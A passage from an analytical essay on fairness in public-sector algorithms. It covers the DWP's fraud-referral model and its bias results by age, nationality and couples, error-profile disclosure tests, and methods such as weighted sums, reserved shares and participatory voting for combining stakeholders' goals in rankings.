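The results for older claimants are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were right little more than half as often. The problem starts at 45, as the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* also reports. Some press coverage says 35, but people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group. The pattern suggests that the model had learned something misleading about older people's requests. It hardly suggests that the department was favouring itself, because its staff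 also wasted time on these referrals.

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Staff refused about the same share of referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the model did not refer non-UK nationals on weaker grounds. Staff might refuse more readily when documents are unfamiliar, which would make unjustified referrals look correct. A few obvious frauds by people using false foreign identities could also raise the refusal rate and hide many weak referrals. Even if every decision was right, honest non-UK nationals still faced a check more than twice as often as honest UK nationals.

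The department regards a result as good if the two ratios move in the same direction. The result for couples met this test because the model referred them a little less often than single claimants, and those referrals were also less often correct. But the test ignores the size of the difference, and referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single claimants. On the assumption in the table, couples faced needless checks about as often as single people but had a fifth as many requests refused. The department called this a sign that the model was working effectively, and its promise of retraining mentioned only age and nationality.

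The department could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Claimants can decline to answer questions about the others, and the department won't analyse the answers unless at least 70 percent of the people the model flags respond. This threshold is a sensible precaution against misleading results, but it leaves race, sex and disability untested. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A survey of a few hundred flagged and unflagged claimants, with more effort to get replies, might fill part of the gap.

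An earlier internal analysis reported differences linked to disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In the later analysis, the Department for Work and Pensions warned that reporting an illness or claiming as a couple can't be used as a proxy for disability or marital status. In October 2026, Ben Spencer asked for results by protected characteristic in a parliamentary question. The minister gave none in the reply published by UK Parliament, but mentioned a commitment to save £14.6 billion through work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31.

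The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the nationality question with access to classified information and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the department assured the IMA that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This is relevant but weak evidence of equal treatment, since Amsterdam's first welfare model didn't use nationality either, yet it wrongly flagged non-Western applicants more often. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens with protected rights faced no increased risk of disadvantage. They may fare better than other non-UK nationals, but the published figures don't separate the two groups.

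### Errors as a sign of whom an agency serves

Cofone and Strandburg would instead use figures like these to judge whether the public is entitled to know more about a system. They look at its error profile, meaning how its mistakes are distributed across types of error and across groups. If the profile is strongly lopsided, they argue, an auditor or court should presume that the public is entitled to know more, and the agency should have to explain and justify the pattern. The agency can rebut the presumption with a good explanation.

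Cofone and Strandburg propose that an agency disclose information in stages. It would first publish error rates, which they think it can do without helping people cheat or giving away trade secrets. If the error rates looked suspicious, the agency would disclose more, such as the main design choices, though some of this might go only to a regulator or court. They treat suspicious error rates as a reason to investigate, not as proof of illegal discrimination.

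Suppose two models each score 1,000 claims, of which 100 contain a £1,000 overpayment. A check costs the agency £100 and causes an honest claimant £300 of hardship. (For simplicity, the example ignores hardship for people who really were overpaid.)

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims found | 80 | 20 |
| Overpaid claims missed | 20 | 80 |
| Correct claims checked | 80 | 20 |
| Claims classified correctly | 90% | 90% |
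| Checks that find an overpayment | 50% | 50% |
| Cost to the agency of checks and missed overpayments | £36,000 | £84,000 |
| Hardship for honest claimants | £24,000 | £6,000 |

The models are equally accurate, but the agency would prefer X and honest claimants would prefer Y. An auditor who knew only the share of checks that found an overpayment could not distinguish the models, because that share is half for both. The auditor would also need to know how many claims each model flagged and which overpayments it missed.

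Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, an agency that chose X would have to explain why four times as many honest people should face a check. It could reasonably answer that X does less harm overall, because X costs the agency and honest claimants £60,000 between them and Y costs them £90,000. This holds unless the hardship of a needless check exceeds £800. An agency that had measured that hardship could easily rebut the presumption, but one that had never considered it would have to start doing so.

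Lopsided errors alone are a poor guide to motive. A legislature may lawfully decide that leaving a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary visit, and any tool that follows this priority will produce many unnecessary visits. An even split of errors isn't a neutral standard either. If only 3 percent of claims are fraudulent and the model is weak, an agency that counts both kinds of error equally will check almost nobody, and nearly all its errors will be missed frauds, even though nobody intended to favour claimants.

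This objection is less damaging than it looks, because the agency initially only has to explain itself, and an agency with a lawful priority should be able to cite the statute or decision that set it. The more serious weakness is that a self-serving objective can produce an even error profile. The hospital model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have looked harmless to anyone who measured its errors against spending, its own target.

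The test would also work only if somebody can demand an answer and knows what to ask. The IMA's inquiry resembled the restricted disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg describe, since a watchdog saw material that the public could not. But the assurance it reported was mainly about which inputs the model used. Under the proposal, the department would instead have to explain why honest non-UK nationals should face more than twice as many checks. That question is more pressing than the one about older claimants, where the department already has its own reason to fix the model. Referrals of non-UK nationals lead to refusals as often as other referrals do, so making fewer of them would mean fewer refusals for the department.

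### Which audits examined the objective

An auditor examining a model's objective has to compare its ranking with something other than the outcome the agency chose to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests. The ACLU and HRDAG researchers examined the objective only partly. They questioned whether removal was a sound target and showed that the county had chosen which families would face more suspicion, but they had no separate measure of harm to children.

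Amsterdam tested for bias but didn't question the goal of finding errors in welfare applications. Australia's Ombudsman didn't test whether people got enough home care.

The DWP also took the objective as given when it analysed its advances model, since it counted every refusal as a success. Even equal results for every group would not have shown whether finding fraudulent requests was worth the delay to honest claimants, or whether the same staff could have done more good by looking for people the department underpays.

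## Methods for combining several parties' goals in one ranking

An agency that wants its checks to serve claimants as well as its own budget still has to combine two sets of goals into one ranking. The simplest way is to multiply each party's gain from a review by a weight and add the results. In the five-claim example, the agency's gain is the overpayment found, and the claimant's gain is the underpayment found minus £100 of hardship. The agency then reviews the two claims with the highest totals.

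| Claim | Agency's gain | Claimant's gain | Total, equal weights | Total, agency counted three times | Total, claimants counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,200 | −£50 | 1,150 | 3,550 | 1,050 |
| B | £600 | −£50 | 550 | 1,750 | 450 |
| C | £100 | £900 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| D | £800 | −£50 | 750 | 2,350 | 650 |
| E | £50 | £700 | 750 | 850 | 2,150 |
| **Reviewed** | | | A, C | A, D | C, E |

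Small disagreements about the weights don't change the list. If a pound to the agency counts as 1 and a pound to a claimant counts as w, C overtakes D when w passes 0.74, and E overtakes A when w passes 1.53. Anyone who values a claimant's pound at between 74p and £1.53 of the agency's money would therefore choose A and C.

More data can't determine what the weight w should be. Reviews reveal how much money is wrong on each claim, and a survey could estimate the hardship, but neither shows how much recovered money would justify a loss to a claimant. An agency could try to infer its weights from past decisions, a kind of problem that *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) studies in simulations. If the agency had always reviewed A and D, it would learn that its w had been below 0.74, but this would only describe its old priorities, not justify them.

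The definition of a gain matters as much as the weights. The table omits the money the agency has to pay out when it finds an underpayment. If the agency subtracts those payments from its own gains, its figure for C falls from £100 to −£900, and equal weights select A and D, because the £1,000 payment is a gain to C and an equal loss to the agency. An agency could therefore say that it weighs everyone equally and still choose the list that recovers the most money.

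### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up gains in 1955. Suppose that each person chooses between risky prospects by maximising expected utility, and that a planner ranks prospects for society in the same way. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the planner must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the order):

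W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

This is roughly because a 50 percent chance of an outcome adds half of that outcome's utility to each person's total and half of its value to the planner's. A weighted sum is the only way of combining people's utilities that gives the planner's correct total for every mix of outcomes.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because utility has no natural unit. If U₁ describes a claimant's choices, 10 × U₁ describes them equally well. Multiplying U₁ by ten and dividing w₁ by ten leaves the planner's ranking unchanged, so the claimant's choices can't fix w₁. Somebody has to judge how a gain to one person compares with a gain to another. Measuring everything in pounds makes that judgement easy to miss, because it counts £50 as the same gain for everyone, though £50 usually matters more to someone on benefits than to a ministry. LaCroix similarly argues that, for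 AI systems in general, engineering alone can't settle whose interests count and institutions have to keep managing the question.

One of Harsanyi's assumptions is also disputed. If two people equally need the only vacant home, a sum with equal weights gives the same score to choosing one of them outright as to tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance. An agency that agrees with Diamond needs to supplement the sum, for example with a lottery for ties.

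### Limits that no ranking may breach

A weighted sum allows a large enough gain to one party to outweigh any loss to another. An agency can prevent this by setting limits before it ranks anyone. Suppose it may recover as much money as possible provided that claimants as a group don't lose. Reviewing A and D would cost claimants £100 between them, so the agency has to choose A and C instead, which recover £1,300. If the limit protects each claimant separately, it rules out A too, because a review leaves that claimant £50 worse off, and the agency can choose only C and E.

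A slightly stricter limit can greatly reduce recoveries. If claimants as a group must gain at least £850, the pair A and C still qualifies. If they must gain at least £900, only the pair C and E does, and recoveries fall from £1,300 to £150. Limits can also conflict. No pair of reviews recovers £1,500 without leaving claimants worse off, although reviewing A, C and D would recover £2,100 and leave claimants £800 better off.

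Limits are best suited to legal entitlements, which an agency isn't free to trade against savings. They are harder to apply to scarce goods, because the agency has to choose what to equalise. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) cites a committee of the Los Angeles homelessness agency, LAHSA, which found that Black and white people received housing resources at equal rates, but Black people returned to homelessness about twice as often. The agency's policy already met a limit requiring equal rates of housing, but would have had to change to meet one requiring equal outcomes.

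### Reserved shares

The agency could instead reserve one review for each party. It would pick A for itself, and an adviser acting for the claimants would pick C. The resulting list is the same as with equal weights, but nobody has to compare one party's pounds with the other's. The claimants would keep their review even if their best claim gained them only £60. Deciding how many reviews each party gets is still a judgement about whose goals matter, and with two reviews the only possible splits are two to none or one each.

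Moon and Guha compare reserved shares with strict ranking for a service that sorts people into categories. Let k be the number of places, n the number of people in a category and S the number in all the categories above it. Under strict ranking, each person's chance of a place is

- 1, if S + n ≤ k
- (k − S) / n, if S < k < S + n
- 0, if S ≥ k

Under reserved shares, each category has a weight. If s is that weight divided by the total of all the weights, each person's chance is

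min(1, s × k / n)

Suppose there are 100 families and 100 single adults. Strict ranking puts every family ahead of every single adult, while the alternative reserves 70 percent of places for families and 30 percent for single adults.

| Places | Strict: families | Strict: single adults | Ratio | Shares: families | Shares: single adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 98% | 42% | 2.3 |
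| 120 | 100% | 20% | 5 | 84% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 105 | 100% | 5% | 20 | 74% | 32% | 2.3 |
| 101 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 71% | 30% | 2.3 |

As places run out under strict ranking, the ratio between categories' chances grows without limit, although the gap in percentage points can never exceed 100. Under reserved shares, the ratio stays constant until one category has enough places for everyone. Moon and Guha argue that a small gap in percentage points may reassure officials, while people waiting for a home may notice how much better somebody else's chances are.

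Moon and Guha focus mainly on groups, such as refugees, whose members fall into several categories. For these groups, the ratio often stops growing. Suppose 80 of 100 refugees and 20 of 100 other people are in the top category. Refugees' chances are then at most four times as good as other people's, however few places there are. The ratio grows without limit only if one group's chance approaches zero while the other's does not.

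Moon and Guha's own example is much milder than the one in the table. They used data on Toronto's shelters from October 2024 and supposed that the city put families first and could house 5 percent of shelter residents. About 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of other residents would get a home, a relative advantage of 26 percent for refugees. Reserving 70 percent of places for families and 30 percent for single adults would halve that advantage to 13 percent.

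A smaller ratio can also leave some people much worse off. With the 101 places in the table, reserved shares would leave about 29 families without a home that strict ranking would have given them. If families really are in more danger, that is a serious loss, and neither formula shows whether fairer chances for single adults justify it.

### Separate tools for separate goals

Instead of combining its goals in one list, an agency could train one model to find overpayments and another to find underpayments, and give each model its own staff. If each team did one review, the two teams would again choose A and C.

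The main advantage is that the teams can act differently. Someone who is probably underpaid doesn't need a review that might suspend their benefit, and a phone call inviting them to report a change might be enough. If the call caused C £20 of hardship instead of £100, C would gain £980 instead of £900. Because a ranking of existing claims can't include people who have never applied, a separate tool could also look for them, as an adviser to Amsterdam's welfare project suggested.

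Dividing staff between the tools again requires the agency to choose weights, and an agency short of money could easily cut the team whose work increases spending. Some claims also contain both kinds of error. C has a £100 overpayment as well as a £1,000 underpayment, so two teams working separately might put the same claimant through two reviews. The agency could avoid the second review by requiring whoever opens a claim to correct every error in it.

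### Learning goals from people who may exaggerate

All these methods need information about what each party wants. An agency could ask people or have a system learn from their behaviour, but people who know their answers will shape the ranking have a reason to exaggerate.

Alignment researchers use the term "assistance game" for a situation where a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. With one person, the game is fully cooperative, because the person benefits from making their goals clear. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people who want different things. The machine pursues some combination of their goals, such as the total, while each person cares about their own.

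Suppose a system averages two requests to decide what share of reviews should look for underpayments. The agency wants 20 percent and the claimants' adviser wants 60 percent, so honest requests would produce 40 percent. If the adviser asks for 100 percent instead, the average rises to the 60 percent the adviser wanted. The agency can respond by asking for zero, which brings the average down to 50 percent. Someone who saw only those last two requests could not tell what either party wanted.

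A better formula can't fully solve this. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where people's demonstrations have little effect on them except through the machine. If a procedure doesn't use chance, and everyone always has one best strategy whatever the others do, then it must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. A procedure that uses chance can meet the same condition only by randomly mixing two-outcome procedures with ones in which a single person chooses.

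The researchers also simulated two people on a small grid, with a machine that inferred one goal from their pooled demonstrations. The second person did best by behaving honestly when the two people's goals overlapped, but did better by taking a misleading route when their goals had nothing in common.

Honest behaviour can also reveal too little about how strongly people prefer an option. If two parties slightly prefer one list and a third would suffer badly from it, their first choices show only a two-to-one vote. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a machine which observes people's choices for a while and then commits to an option can go on choosing the wrong one indefinitely. To compare utilities between people, they assume that everyone's utilities add up to the same total, which fixes the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

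In their follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) offer a partial remedy. They show that people have less reason to mislead the machine if their demonstrations have real consequences for them, and none if those consequences are large enough. They calculate the effect for a simple vote by three people on three options. When votes had no direct consequences, a third of possible preferences gave the voter a reason to lie. That share fell to a ninth when voters cared as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the machine's decision.

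An agency could use this idea with caseworkers by letting them spend some of their own hours on the cases they think most urgent and learning from their choices. It is a much worse way to learn from claimants, who would have to give something up to be believed, because people without money for food have the least to give up. It also would not remove the incentive that some Los Angeles case managers had to coach their clients' answers, since a higher score could get a client a home.

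### A food charity's voting rule

The most detailed attempt to let several parties write a ranking rule together comes from 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. It collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff called dispatchers chose the recipients, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might mean longer drives for volunteers.

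Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with a charity's donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff to design a rule for choosing who receives donations. *WeBuildAI* describes the process. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and recent donations. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of those who completed every stage, ten said the trained model represented them better and five chose their own rule.

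For each donation, all 23 participants' models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, a model's first choice gets m − 1 points, its second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. In the five-claim example, the agency's order is A, D, B, C, E. The claimants' order is C, E, then A, B and D tied with one point each. A and C finish with five points each, D with four, and B and E with three. Because the Borda rule ignores the size of a gain, C would get the same points if its claimant were owed £10,000.

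Participants set the groups' voting weights themselves. On average they gave 46 percent to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about five times as much say as each recipient organisation. Participants said the staff should have more say because they knew the whole operation.

The researchers tested the rule on 1,760 past donations. The less-favoured half of organisations would have received about 20 percent of donations, up from 5 percent under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent, while the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. So a better rule could improve on the dispatchers' habits in both fairness and efficiency. These results are simulated, though, and some recipients or volunteers might have turned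 down the new matches.

Lee and colleagues built the tool into the charity's existing software and had participants try it on a laptop. It shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice, as most participants wanted.

In Pittsburgh, the clients who eat the food had no vote. The researchers explained that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at recipient organisations spoke for them. Those staff probably know a good deal about their clients' needs, but they also have to consider the needs of their organisation.

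How the researchers asked about priorities affected the answers. One staff member gave more weight to income and poverty when writing a rule, but focused on travel time when comparing pairs, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. She eventually chose the model trained on the pairs. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and learned by asking that many didn't.

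### Can a voting rule protect a minority?

Later work tests other ways to combine such models. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging everyone's scoring weights can shut out a minority completely. If 60 percent of people want exactly the opposite ranking from the other 40 percent, the average always produces the majority's ranking.

One proposed method treats each person's weights as the direction of an arrow and finds the direction that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrows. In the 60–40 case, this "angular mean" lies 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 from the minority's. Its ranking agrees with the majority on 60 percent of pairs and with the minority on 40 percent. The method provably gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement over time, provided that the cases to be ranked are spread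 evenly in all directions.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a random order would match each person's preferences on half of all pairs on average, so the 40 percent minority would do better with a lottery. The compromise in this example also gives most of its weight to a feature that neither group cares about. An agency would probably struggle to defend such a list to either group.

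Baharav and colleagues tested five combining rules on the Pittsburgh charity's data, and all performed about equally well because participants' priorities were fairly similar. The choice of participants may have mattered more than the choice of rule. The rules' results differed more when the researchers kept only the two most divisive features in each dataset. In the kidney allocation data, the ordinary average then gave the worst-served of 404 people only 0.3 times their proportional share, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times. But one person's share is so small that a ranking giving them 3.3 times that share still matches their preferences on less than 1 percent of pairs.

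In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for allocating a shared budget, participants decide together before voting how much individual votes and shared values should count. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their part of a virtual budget. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using WeBuildAI's voting to govern AI systems built from many contributors' models, but the paper's own test systems were run centrally.

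### Asking housing officials what they value

Vayanos and colleagues try to infer the weights officials would choose if they could state them. Few people can say how many returns to homelessness they would accept for a fairer result between racial groups, but most can choose between two policies. The method uses a series of these choices to rule out weights that don't fit them, with some allowance for inconsistent answers. It then recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most a policy could fall short of the best one under any of the remaining weights.

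The five-claim example shows why a few questions can be enough. If a director prefers reviewing A and C to reviewing A and D, w must be above 0.74. If the director also prefers A and C to C and E, w must be below 1.53. The agency then knows which list to use without knowing w exactly.

Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 single adults in 16 US regions to design 25 possible housing policies. They described each policy by 17 features: the expected number of people still housed a year later, two measures of how simple the policy was, and 14 measures of fairness by race, age and gender. They then simulated 50 officials with different priorities. After each simulated official answered seven questions, the researchers' method always recommended that official's favourite policy if the answers were consistent, and one of the official's top six if they weren't.

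No real official answered these questions. Vayanos and colleagues had discussed the problem with LAHSA's policymakers but had only planned to use the method with them. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) later tested it on online crowd workers, who considered policies for allocating scarce resources to COVID-19 patients. With the method's questions, 21 percent more workers were recommended a policy they preferred than with random questions. This is useful evidence that the method works with real people, but crowd workers, unlike officials, don't have to defend a policy to patients or a city council.

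Even if the method works perfectly, it would make LAHSA's policy more closely fit the values of its officials, who would also decide whether to adopt it. Homeless people could answer the same questions, perhaps with different features, since they might care more about how long they wait or where the home is than about how simple the policy is. If they and the officials preferred different policies, LAHSA would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.
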